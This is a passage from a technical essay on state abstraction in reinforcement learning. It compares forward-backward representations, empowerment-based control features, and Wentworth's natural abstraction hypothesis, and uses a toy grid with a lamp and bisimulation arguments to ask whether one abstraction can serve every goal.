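Choosing the features is therefore the critical step. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty of choosing them the "curse of φ" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists several common sources of features, including networks trained to reconstruct their inputs, tell examples apart, or predict their own future outputs. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the resulting policy is optimal if the reward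 is a weighted sum of the learned features.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a way to avoid choosing features beforehand. Their forward-backward representation consists of two learned functions, here written f and b, whose outputs are lists of d numbers. A third list, z, selects a policy π_z, which in each state takes the action with the largest product f(s, a, z) · z. Training adjusts f and b until

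M(s, a; s′, a′) = f(s, a, z) · b(s′, a′) × ρ(s′, a′)

for every policy π_z, where ρ(s′, a′) is the share of the training data in which action a′ occurs in state s′. No reward enters this phase.

Given a reward function r, the agent averages r(s′, a′) b(s′, a′) over its data and uses the result as z. Substituting the equation for M into the formula for Q gives Q(s, a) = f(s, a, z) · z. The policy π_z maximizes this quantity, so it always takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function, and any policy that does this is optimal. The agent therefore obtains an optimal policy by computing one average, without planning or further training.

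### How well this works

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation requires d to be at least the number of states times the number of actions, which is 90 in the grid. Such a representation merges no states, which is an example of a more general limit on serving every goal at once. With a smaller d, the error in the predicted values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with b as zero. They suggested training b only on the part of the state that future rewards are likely to depend on, and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man they used the position of the player's character.

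Di Ventura and colleagues measured the errors in Four Rooms, a maze whose 104 states are few enough to calculate each error exactly. Their features recorded which block of the maze the agent was in, so the features were themselves a state abstraction and could not represent a reward that varied within a block. Smaller blocks removed this error, but with more features, methods that had to generalize across goals made larger errors in their learned predictions. The forward-backward method had no error from representing rewards, but it lost accuracy by compressing M. The total error was similar for all the methods.

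Results on larger problems are just as uneven. Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods on ten simulated domains, mostly involving robots. The agents trained without rewards and then received new goals. The team's simplified version of the forward-backward method learns predictions for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy in a single step. It scored 24% higher than the original on average and was best or nearly best in five domains. With a four-legged robot, it scored 645 and the original scored 246. With a two-legged walker, both versions scored about 400, while another method reached 619. In a task of moving a single cube, the two versions scored 3 and 2, while the best method scored 30.

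These agents learned from large collections of varied behaviour. Jeen (2024) showed in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that forward-backward methods overestimate the value of actions missing from the data when the dataset is small or lacks variety. These methods also fail when the agent sees only part of the state, because it can then misidentify both its state and its goal. An agent can prepare for many goals without rewards, but its features, data and representation size limit which ones.

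### Why dynamics alone settle nothing

An agent cannot determine which features to keep by requiring only that its representation predict itself. This requirement keeps only the second condition of bisimulation, that the current group and the action determine the probabilities of the next group. In the grid, sorting the 18 states by column, row, square or lamp meets this condition. So does putting them all into one group, because the agent can then always predict the next group perfectly.

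Neural networks also find the solution of giving every observation the same output. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) points out that such a network has zero prediction error on any dataset but is useless for planning. The problem matters because many apparently different abstraction methods rely on self-prediction, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues showed in *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024).

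Researchers can prevent the collapse by changing how the network learns. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the part of the network that makes predictions must learn faster than the representation, and that training must not alter the representation to make the target easier to predict. Researchers commonly meet the second condition by having the network predict the output of a frozen copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this provably prevents collapse at least in linear networks. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that collapse leads to poor performance on new goals, and that adding a penalty to keep the features distinct from one another makes self-prediction competitive with more complex methods.

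But preventing collapse does not determine which distinctions are worth keeping. In an idealized setting, *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning* shows that training breaks the transition probabilities down into patterns, some of which persist more strongly than others across steps. In the grid, patterns in the agent's position persist, while those involving the lamp vanish after one step. A small representation that favoured persistent patterns would lose information about the lamp first, even if a later goal depended on it.

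Something outside the representation therefore has to determine what is predicted. For causal states it is the observations, which may include every leaf on every tree, and for successor features it is the set of features. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) uses "outcomes", compact observations that matter for reward but are not specific to one task. Its outcome-predictive state representations describe a state by predictions of these outcomes. In the paper's experiments, agents used this representation to learn skills from demonstrations and then learned new tasks considerably faster.

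Vereecken and colleagues prove that a related abstraction allows optimal transfer between "plannable" problems, in which an agent that reacts to each state can do no better than one that fixes its actions in advance. Goals A and B are plannable because every move has a predictable result. Goal C is not plannable because, if the lamp starts on, an agent that watches it can expect 5.5, while one that fixes its actions in advance can expect only the first reward of 1. Later presses are as likely to lose 1 as to gain it.

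### Keeping what the agent can control

An agent can also train its representation to identify which action took it from one state to another. This is impossible if the representation puts all states in one group, so the one-group solution fails. Details that no action affects should drop out because they don't help identify the action.

AC-State, which Alex Lamb and colleagues published in 2022, works this way. It encodes the present observation and one from k steps later, then uses both encodings to predict the first action the agent took between them. The encoding provably captures everything relevant to control and nothing else under certain assumptions, including that transitions are deterministic and that whoever collected the data did not act on irrelevant details. The second assumption would fail if an agent pursuing goal C collected data in the grid, pressing when the lamp was on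 and moving at random when it was off. When the agent stayed on the same square, the lamp would show whether it had pressed or walked into a wall, so keeping the lamp in the encoding would help AC-State predict the action.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, tested this weakness in a maze with one added dimension of random noise. AC-State's representation encoded little of the noise when it had little influence on the actions in the data, and more as that influence grew. The representation can therefore depend on the goals of whoever collects the data, even though it is supposed to be learned before any goal is chosen.

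Bastankhah and colleagues therefore study a method that also determines how the agent should behave while it learns. The agent maximizes empowerment, a measure of how many different futures it can reliably bring about. It has a collection of policies, called skills, and chooses one of them, Z, in state s₀. The empowerment of s₀ is

E(s₀) = the largest possible I(Z; S⁺ | s₀),

where S⁺ is a later state and I is mutual information, the amount that seeing S⁺ reveals about which skill the agent used. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the skills. In the centre square of the grid, the five actions lead to five different squares, so empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and have the same result as pressing. That leaves three distinct outcomes and about 1.58 bits. The lamp adds nothing, because seeing it afterwards reveals nothing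 about what the agent did.

To maximize empowerment, the agent trains a network to predict the skill from the first and last states. Bastankhah and colleagues use a separate representation for each state. The forward representation encodes the first state and groups states by what the agent can do next. The backward representation encodes the last state and groups states by how the agent could have got there. The backward representation may group a locked door with an open one if the agent reaches both by the same route, but the forward representation separates them because the agent can do more when the door is open.

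### What empowerment preserves

The theory divides each state into three parts: y, which the agent can influence; w, which it cannot influence but which affects how y changes; and e, which it cannot influence and which has no effect on y. A boat's position is an example of y, the current an example of w, and the colour of the sky an example of e. The transition probabilities then factor as

P(s′ | s, a) = P(y′ | y, w, a) × P(w′ | w) × P(e′ | e).

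Bastankhah and colleagues call y and w together the control-relevant features. They prove that an agent can reach maximum empowerment with skills that ignore e. Future values of e carry no information about the skill, and the agent can, without losing empowerment, replace any skill that reacts to e with one that ignores it. Both of the agent's representations ignore e if the agent prefers skills that ignore e, the representations keep only what they need to identify the skill, and every value of e can eventually lead to every other.

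Proposition 5.7 shows that in some environments these representations do not keep all of y and w, even when combined. In the proof, the agent reaches two states, H and K, in the same ways. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. Empowerment favours actions with clearly different results, so the agent never uses the third action, and its representations merge H and K.

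Merging H and K does no harm if rewards depend only on where the agent ends up, because the third action just mixes the results of the other two. It can do harm if actions have costs. Suppose reaching J is worth 1, reaching L is worth nothing, the first two actions cost 0.6 each, and the third is free. From H, the sure route to J is best, with a net value of 0.4 against 0.2 for the free action. From K, the free action is best, with 0.5 against 0.4 for the sure route. An agent that has merged H and K cannot choose correctly in both.

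Proposition 5.8 gives conditions that rule out such losses. The control-relevant features must change deterministically, and for any two of their possible values there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach either in exactly n steps. If the agent then maximizes its empowerment over n steps, its backward representation separates all states that differ in a control-relevant feature. This is because the agent uses at least one skill to reach each attainable outcome, and under deterministic changes a skill that leads to one outcome never leads to another, so different outcomes imply different skills.

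The second condition fails whenever w changes deterministically and the agent cannot influence it, as with a gate that opens and closes on a timer. From any given start, w has only one possible value after n steps, so the agent can never reach two states with different values of w from the same start in the same time. The proposition guarantees that the representation keeps what the agent can influence, but it does not apply to environments with changing features that the agent cannot influence.

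According to Remark 5.9, under the same conditions, the backward representation corresponds to the most general bisimulation that preserves all control-relevant features. If rewards depend only on those features, grouping states by them is a bisimulation, because e affects neither the rewards nor which group comes next. A particular reward might allow some of these groups to be merged, but the empowerment method keeps them separate in case a later reward depends on the difference between them.

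### Experiments with noise

Bastankhah and colleagues tested these ideas in three simulated environments: a maze, a four-legged robot, and a kitchen seen through a camera. They added noise to each environment that persisted over time and that the agent could not influence. They trained agents with METRA, an existing algorithm for learning skills without rewards, and then varied one dimension of the state at a time to see how much the representation changed. In all three environments, the representation changed at least roughly 1,000 times more with the relevant dimensions than with the noise. When they froze the representations and trained new agents on them with ordinary rewards, those agents did substantially better than agents that received the noisy states directly.

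In the maze, the representation retained the agent's position, and a linear formula could recover both coordinates from it almost perfectly. The separation also held with much larger networks and with kinds of noise absent from training. The experiments do not match the theory exactly, because the theory requires separate forward and backward representations, while current algorithms learn only one.

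In another experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues compared this approach with a neural network trained to approximate a bisimulation metric. At first, the reward in a maze rose as the agent neared a particular point, so it depended on both x and y. When they changed the reward to depend only on x, the network's representation became much less sensitive to y. This suits the new reward but handicaps the agent when the next goal lies at a particular y.

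The bisimulation network also began to encode the noise when the noise persisted over time, although the reward did not depend on it. The coarsest exact bisimulation would have ignored the noise. Bastankhah and colleagues attribute the network's encoding of it to the network's model of the next state, which learned to predict the noise. The weakness is therefore in this way of approximating bisimulation rather than in the definition of bisimulation.

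### Back to the grid

The grid satisfies the conditions of Proposition 5.8. Movement is deterministic, and from the centre square the agent can reach any of the nine squares in exactly two steps, since it can press when it needs to stay where it is. The agent's square is control-relevant and the lamp is not, so the control view gives nine groups of two states each.

| What the agent requires of its abstraction | Coarsest grouping | Number of groups | Goals it serves |
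|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts its own next group | everything together | 1 | none |
| It is a bisimulation for goal A | by column | 3 | A |
| It predicts all future observations | by square | 9 | A and B |
| It keeps all control-relevant features | by square | 9 | A and B |
| It gives exact values for every reward | no merging | 18 | A, B and C |

Grouping by square is the common refinement of the partitions for goals A and B. An agent that learned this grouping before receiving either goal could pursue both and switch between them without learning a new abstraction. However, its model would need 405 transition probabilities instead of the 45 that suffice for goal A alone.

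The grouping is useless for goal C because an agent that ignores the lamp cannot tell when to press, so the best total it can expect is zero. The experiments with noise could not have revealed this failure, because none of their rewards depended on the noise.

Defenders of the control view can correctly reply that Bastankhah and colleagues claim their representation is sufficient for rewards that depend only on control-relevant features, and goal C is not such a reward. But this reply concedes that the abstraction is goal-independent only for a restricted class of goals. The agent and its environment determine what the agent can influence, but it is a further assumption that the agent's goals depend on nothing else. Many ordinary goals violate this assumption, such as a photographer's goal of taking a picture in the right light, which depends on the sun and is outside the photographer's control.

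The lamp would count as control-relevant if the state included a running score that rose when the agent pressed with the lamp on and fell when it pressed with the lamp off, because the agent can influence the score and the lamp affects how the score changes. Proposition 5.8 would no longer apply, because the lamp changes at random. But a designer would add this score only because of goal C. A different goal might call for a score that depended on some other feature the agent cannot influence, so the designer would still be using the reward to decide what the agent should keep.

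## The view that the world supplies the same abstractions to every capable agent

The control view fails for goal C because it has to assume something about which goals the agent will have. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the structure of the physical world makes much of this assumption unnecessary. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he claims that for most systems, the information that matters far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also claims that many different kinds of minds will learn roughly the same low-dimensional summaries and use them as concepts. Each summary is a state abstraction because it groups together the world states that give it the same value.

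Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle in Daniel Filan's AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The bottle contains more than 10²³ particles, but about six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Someone who wants to drink from the bottle and someone who wants to throw it away can plan with the same few numbers.

### Information that survives distance

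Wentworth's mathematical argument starts with a series of nested shells around some part of the world. Whatever is inside a shell can influence the outside only through the shell. Each shell therefore receives information about the centre only from the one before, as in the children's game of telephone, so the amount of information cannot rise as it passes outwards. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and from then on each shell passes on almost everything it carries about the centre. Wentworth concludes, in the "telephone theorem", that only information transmitted almost perfectly stays relevant at great distances, because noise destroys the rest. Time can take the place of distance, as in the grid with the lamp, where information about the agent's position outlasts information about the lamp.

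The theorem is about the limit of large distances, and most concepts concern shorter ones. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing beside the machine but not to someone in another galaxy. Direction matters too. Filan raised the case of a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another, pointing elsewhere, that broadcasts the occupants' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that shells drawn in different directions may give different abstractions.

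Wentworth argued that an agent can affect distant things only through information that reaches them, so it has a reason to care about the same summaries. He acknowledged that the mathematics did not yet cover which agents would converge. He also pointed to how children learn words. By his rough count, a brute-force search through all the rules for classifying a one-megabyte image would take about 2 to the power of a million examples to find the right rule for "apple", yet a baby needs one or two. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about what can be a concept. Those expectations might reflect the structure of the world, but they might also come from the kind of brain all babies share.

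### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a more exact form. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain what an agent observes. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: for an agent that knows Λ, the two parts are independent, so neither helps to predict the other.
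2. Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to determine Λ, so an agent can still recover Λ if the other part is missing.

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. An agent can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks share no other information.

In a smaller example, a bag holds two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it five times, and later tosses it five more times. The coin's identity is a latent that meets the mediation condition exactly, because the first batch of tosses helps to predict the second only by revealing which coin it is. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because five tosses reduce the uncertainty about the coin from one bit to about 0.04 bits on average.

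With only one toss in each batch, the coin's identity is a poor natural latent, because a single toss leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. A constant can be recovered from either toss, but the two tosses match 82% of the time, and a constant explains none of the 0.32 bits of information they share. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and the parts are independent given that feature. Many pairs of observations have no such feature.

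### What the theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ (mediation), and that an agent can calculate another latent, Λ′, from either X₁ or X₂ alone (redundancy). For any given value of Λ, the results of the two calculations must be independent, because X₁ and X₂ are. They must also always be equal, because both are Λ′. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the value of Λ fixes the value of Λ′.

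The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with the same coin. Knowing one batch of tosses leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

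A second theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. No other kind of latent guarantees this, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one, so both choices satisfy mediation, and Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

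A translation is guaranteed to exist, but it may be hard to find, and Bob may never calculate Alice's summary himself, since his own latent may be much finer than hers. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth noted that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still behave optimally, even though the steps in between would look like noise. He therefore expects shared concepts to come from selection for strategies that still work when the data change slightly, rather than from optimality alone.

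Neither theorem includes a reward function, but the mediation condition still excludes some agents because of their goals. In the grid, let X₁ be the state before the agent presses and X₂ the state afterwards. The natural latent is the agent's square, because both states reveal it and the lamp's two states are independent. An agent with goal A needs only the column, which does not satisfy mediation because the row before pressing still predicts the row afterwards. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the square can be recovered from this agent's abstraction, and it cannot be, because the column does not determine the row.

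Redundancy is also a strict requirement. A stochastic latent is looser, requiring only that either part give as much information about the latent as both parts together. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) argues that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a coarser one that each part approximately determines. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Neither observation determines the exact temperature, but if both depend on the same threshold, either one determines which side of it the temperature is on.

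That proof contained an invalid step, and David Lorell followed with a computer-checked replacement in August 2026. The replacement bounds the coarser latent's total error at 1,771 times the original latent's, and further work has reduced the factor to 96. Even at 96, an original error of 0.01 bits allows an error of up to 0.96 bits, almost the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

### The choice of parts

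Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some way of dividing their observations into parts, but the division can change which variables are natural latents. Suppose two switches are always in the same position, up or down with equal probability. If the parts are the positions of the two switches, the shared position is a natural latent. But the same facts can also be described by the position of the first switch and whether the second matches it. The second always matches, so these parts share no information, and the natural latent is a constant.

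Wentworth answers this kind of objection by arguing that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Things interact with their neighbours, so it makes sense to divide the world into local parts rather than group five distant regions together. But physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and the particles' distances from it, which mixes information from separate places. A rule that allowed only local parts would exclude some descriptions that scientists find useful.

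Comparing several choices of parts can also help the hypothesis, because it can separate quantities that a single choice combines. All patches of a metal gear share its speed of rotation and its temperature, so the natural latent over the patches is the pair, and the definition does not separate the two. But if one of the parts is a patch of the casing, which is as warm as the gear but does not rotate, the natural latent is the temperature alone.

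### Pressure and the single particle

In February 2024, Martín Soto suggested to Wentworth that natural abstractions depend on goals. Soto argued that pressure is a useful summary of a gas for anyone who cares about large-scale patterns, but not for an agent that cares about the exact position of one particle.

Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for that agent. Pressure, temperature and volume together capture almost everything about the gas's current state that helps predict its later state, provided the two times are not too close together. The particle's later position is part of that later state, so the same three quantities also summarize the information relevant to predicting it.

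Soto objected that the pressure gives no information about where the particle is. Sorting the states of the gas by pressure and sorting them by the particle's position are unrelated, much like sorting the grid by column and by row. Tracking either the pressure or the position does not help an agent that cares about the other.

Wentworth answered that an agent cannot freely choose which distinctions to track. Its observations have limited precision, and the motion of the molecules is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If each collision multiplies the error in a molecule's position by ten, predicting past each collision takes one more decimal digit of precision. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so an agent would need billions of digits to predict the molecule's position one second ahead. With realistic sensors, the agent can predict no better than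 it could from pressure, temperature and volume alone, and its only choice is whether to discard even more information.

Soto then restated the position, saying that an agent's sensors determine which distinctions it can draw and its limited computing power forces it to discard some of them. Pressure, temperature and volume are natural because they keep almost all the useful information that remains. Natural abstractions therefore depend on the observer's sensors. They may also depend on its goal, if the summary need only predict a particular variable instead of everything the sensors can detect. Wentworth agreed with all of it.

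Much of the disagreement came from using two different standards. Wentworth's summary is sufficient, meaning that nothing else the agent can observe would improve its predictions. Soto was asking whether the summary is useful. In a sealed container of known size, the particle will be about equally likely to be anywhere, whatever the pressure, so an agent that cared only about this particle could ignore the pressure without loss. Wentworth had allowed for a similar case, noting that an agent interested only in the tenth most significant bit of a particle's position cannot predict that bit at all and so has no use for any abstraction.

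The argument from chaos covers goals about the later state of the gas, but not rewards that depend on what the agent can observe now. In James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment, a tiny being separates fast molecules from slow ones by opening a shutter at the right moments. It needs information about each approaching molecule, which the pressure does not provide. Goal C has the same structure, except that the agent can easily see the lamp, while Maxwell's being needs extraordinary sensors.

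Soto also asked why goal-dependence did not worry Wentworth, who hopes to find recognizable concepts inside AI systems. An AI might acquire a goal about some obscure molecular pattern, and its abstractions might change to suit that goal. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. For example, a player who will learn a game's winning condition late has reason to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools beforehand. Wentworth connected this with his "Gooder Regulator" theorem, which concerns agents that learn late what they need to achieve. Such an agent benefits from tracking many abstractions and being able to learn others as needed. He argued that humans have this ability, so they could probably understand the molecular pattern too if they paid attention to it.

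Soto found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument. People cannot see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras, and two capable agents that kept extending their senses in this way might eventually be able to draw similar distinctions. However, this changes the claim from which abstractions agents use to which ones they could learn.

### Two goals for one board

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) describes two systems that differ only in their utility functions, the rules that score outcomes. Both play on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. Each system sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps the system receives a score, and the board resets to a random pattern.

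The first system, here called the halves player, gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. The second, the rim player, gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the central four-by-four square. Either could play perfectly with a long table listing the right action for each pixel and colour. If the programs have to be short, the halves player needs to check only the pixel's colour and which half the cursor is in, while the rim player needs to check the colour and whether the cursor is on the rim or in the centre. The post concludes that each system would learn the concepts that suit its own goal and not the other's. Their sensors, environment and constraints are the same, so only the goals can explain the difference.

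These two goals are unrelated in the sense that a perfect board for the halves player scores the same under the rim player's rule as a random board does on average. It earns 18 of the 36 possible points, ten for white pixels on the lower part of the rim and eight for black pixels in the upper part of the centre.

But the concepts in question group pixels rather than states. To predict its score after any sequence of moves and flips, each system needs to know the cursor's position and the colour of every pixel. Bisimulation therefore merges no states under either goal when plenty of time is left in the game. The two systems need the same information about the board but differ in how they use it to choose actions.

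Neither grouping is a natural latent of the board if the reset chooses each pixel's colour independently, because no pixel then carries information about any other. If the reset instead gave all the rim pixels one random colour and all the central pixels another, any rim pixel would reveal the colour of the whole rim. That colour would be a natural latent, and even the halves player could use it to describe the starting board more briefly. The original game shows that a goal can create concepts that the world does not supply, but it is a weak test of whether agents share the ones it does, because random boards supply so few.

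One reader suggested putting both systems on the same board. The halves player would then need the concepts of rim and centre to predict what the other system was about to do.

### A discrete set of abstractions

In a comment on the post, Wentworth agreed that agents can be expected to converge only if they share most of their environment, but he did not accept that they need similar goals. He said that a lack of convergence between agents with different goals would be one of the most standard ways for the hypothesis to turn out false. He also required that the goals reward fairly general capabilities and that the agents acquire those capabilities.

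According to Wentworth, each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent can use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them. A narrow agent typically uses a subset. Wentworth argues that only natural abstractions let an agent reason both efficiently and correctly. An agent can do without one by reasoning at a lower level, but that may take exponentially more computation or data. It can also use a summary that does not fit the world, but then its predictions will be wrong.

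The post had already addressed part of this reply with the example of honeybees, whose dances show other bees where to find nectar. People can learn what the dances mean, but it took researchers years of deliberate study. The post argues that this is hardly a case of different minds "naturally" converging.

### Which claims could fail

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "natural". Natural abstractions are independent of the goal by definition if the word means sufficient for predicting whatever the agent's sensors can detect, but they depend on the goal if it means useful to a particular agent. The hypothesis also allows narrow agents to use only a subset of the natural abstractions. This excludes many apparent counterexamples, because a narrow agent that merely lacks a concept is consistent with the hypothesis.

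The hypothesis claims that the set of natural abstractions is discrete. For example, agents that monitor a gear might track its speed, its temperature, both or neither. Evidence against this claim would be capable agents that tracked a continuous range of mixtures, such as the speed multiplied by various powers of the temperature, with a different mixture for each goal. For a fair test, researchers would have to list the natural abstractions before examining the agents, because otherwise they could add any concept they found to the list.

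Such a list could become very long if it had to include everything that suits some goal. In the pixel game, each of the 2³⁶ possible target boards defines a goal of the same form as the two in the post. More than 34 billion ways of dividing the pixels into two groups suit at least one of these goals.

*Abstractions are not Natural* also suggests a theorem that would support the hypothesis, namely that no agent can do better than random at a goal that cannot be stated in terms of natural abstractions. The tenth bit of the particle's position fits this pattern. If the rim is not a natural abstraction, the rim player does not fit, because it can earn all 36 points. A theorem of this kind would have to exclude worlds as easy to observe and control as the pixel board.

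The post also reports Alex Altair's proposal that small changes to a utility function would change an agent's abstractions only slightly, and that a large change in abstractions would require "exponentially different" utility functions. If so, a wide variety of agents could share most of their abstractions, even if some strange goals produced strange ones. The post notes that testing this requires a way to measure the difference between two goals and between two sets of abstractions.

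The first half of Altair's proposal is true of bisimulation metrics, which change only gradually with the reward. The second half is false on the most obvious measures of difference. Goals A and B in the grid assign different rewards to only 12 of the 90 combinations of state and action, and each can be stated in one short sentence, yet their partitions share no distinction. The two scoring rules in the pixel game are just as short. Defenders of the proposal would need a measure that places the two goals in each pair far apart, and a reason for choosing it other than that their abstractions differ.

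## Whether one abstraction can be right for every goal

Each of the three views makes some assumption about which goals an agent may have. For a given class of goals, one can work out exactly how far an agent may merge states and still be ready for every goal in the class. If the class contains every possible reward function, the agent cannot merge any states, but narrower classes allow more merging.

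### If any reward is possible

For any two distinct states s and t, there is a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every action in s and 0 in every other state. Because the rewards in s and t differ, no bisimulation for this goal can group them together. The only partition that is a bisimulation for every reward function is therefore the one that merges no states.

The looser criteria Q*-irrelevance and a*-irrelevance also separate s from every other state. Under the same goal, an agent that starts anywhere else receives no reward until it reaches s, so its optimal value is at most γ times V*(s). Even π*-irrelevance, which requires only a shared optimal action, cannot merge s and t for every goal. Suppose a goal gives a penalty of 1 for every action except a in state s and every action except b in state t, where a and b are different actions. The agent can avoid every penalty, so a is the only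 optimal action in s, and b is the only one in t.

Tolerating small errors doesn't help either, because under the goal that gives reward only in s, the bisimulation distance between s and t is at least 1, the size of the largest reward.

Even a few goals can cause this problem. Goals A, B and C were enough to separate all 18 states of the grid, and so is a single goal that gives a different reward in each state. If a designer chooses each state's reward at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that any two match exactly is zero. In that sense, almost every reward function rules out exact merging. Similarly, research on value equivalence found that a model that has to pass enough tests must match the whole environment.

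Abstraction is useful because the goals people give to agents depend on only some features of the state. The goal of moving into the right column, for example, depends on only one.

### Goals that depend on one feature

Let f be a feature of the state, meaning anything that has a definite value in each state, such as the agent's column. Consider all the goals whose reward depends only on this feature and on the action:

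r(s, a) = g(f(s), a), where g can be any function.

Goal A belongs to this class if f is the column, and goal C belongs to it if f is the lamp.

Dean and Givan designed their algorithm to start from any partition of the states, not just the one that groups them by reward. They proved that every starting partition has exactly one coarsest refinement that is consistent, meaning that it meets the second condition of bisimulation, the one about transition probabilities. The coarsest consistent refinement of the partition by f therefore works for every goal in the class, and no coarser partition does.

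This refinement is a bisimulation for every goal in the class. Two states in the same group have the same value of f, so they give the same reward for every action, whatever g is. That meets the first condition of bisimulation, and the refinement meets the second by construction. Conversely, for each value of f, the class includes a goal that gives a reward of 1 when f has that value and 0 otherwise. A partition that is a bisimulation for all these goals must separate states with different values of f, and it must also be consistent. The algorithm finds the coarsest partition with both properties.

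The following table gives the result for several features of the grid.

| What the reward may depend on, besides the action | What the agent must record | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 1 |
| the lamp | lamp | 2 |
| the column | column | 3 |
| whether the lamp is on and the agent is in the middle row | row, and the lamp when in the middle row | 4 |
| whether the agent is in the top-left corner | square | 9 |
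| the square | square | 9 |
| the square and the lamp | everything | 18 |

The first line is the collapse into a single group that is a problem in self-predictive learning. The line for the square matches the empowerment result, where f stands for the control-relevant features.

The number of groups can be much larger than the number of values the feature has. Whether the agent is in the top-left corner is a yes-or-no feature, but the agent has to distinguish all nine squares to predict it. From the square below the corner, the agent can reach it by moving up once, while from the bottom-right square it has to move up twice and left twice. An agent whose only goal is to reach that corner would need the same nine groups as one that might have to reach any square.

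The transition probabilities therefore determine which groupings are consistent, and the class of goals determines which of those to use. The number of consistent groupings varies greatly between environments. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, list every consistent grouping of a chain with eight states and find ten among 4,140 possible partitions. They also note that if nothing in the environment ever changes, every partition is consistent. The choice of grouping then depends entirely on the goals.

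In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use consistent groupings to describe the levels of organisation in systems such as brains and computers. A computer program that adds two numbers gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the chip are doing, so the program's variables form a level that one can predict without information about lower levels. Rosas and colleagues arrange all such levels in a hierarchy that depends only on the system. They also define a version of causal states that has to predict only a single feature, and someone has to choose that feature.

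### Two goals can need a distinction that neither needs alone

For goals A, B and C, an agent can use the common refinement of their partitions, but this approach can fail elsewhere, as the example of an action that leads to random corners showed. A smaller environment shows what an agent can lose when this approach fails.

The environment has two starting states, s₁ and s₂. From s₁, the next state is 00 or 11, with equal probability. From s₂, it is 01 or 10, also with equal probability. The agent sees these two bits and answers 0 or 1, which ends the episode. Under goal 1, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the first bit. Under goal 2, it receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the second.

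Under goal 1, only the first bit matters, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 from either starting state. The coarsest bisimulation therefore merges s₁ with s₂, 00 with 01, and 10 with 11. Under goal 2, the coarsest bisimulation also merges s₁ with s₂, because the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 from either state. Both starting states have value γ under either goal, since the agent can always name the relevant bit.

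Now suppose the agent receives both rewards. From s₁ the two bits always match, so a single answer earns 2, and s₁ is worth 2γ. From s₂ the bits always differ, so either answer earns 1, and s₂ is worth γ. If γ is 0.9, an agent that could not tell the two states apart might accept an extra reward of 0.1 to start in s₂ and give up 0.9 in discounted later reward.

The common refinement of the two partitions separates all four pairs of bits but still merges s₁ with s₂. It is not a bisimulation, because s₁ leads to 00 half the time and s₂ never does. As with the corners, each bit's probabilities do not determine how often the two bits match.

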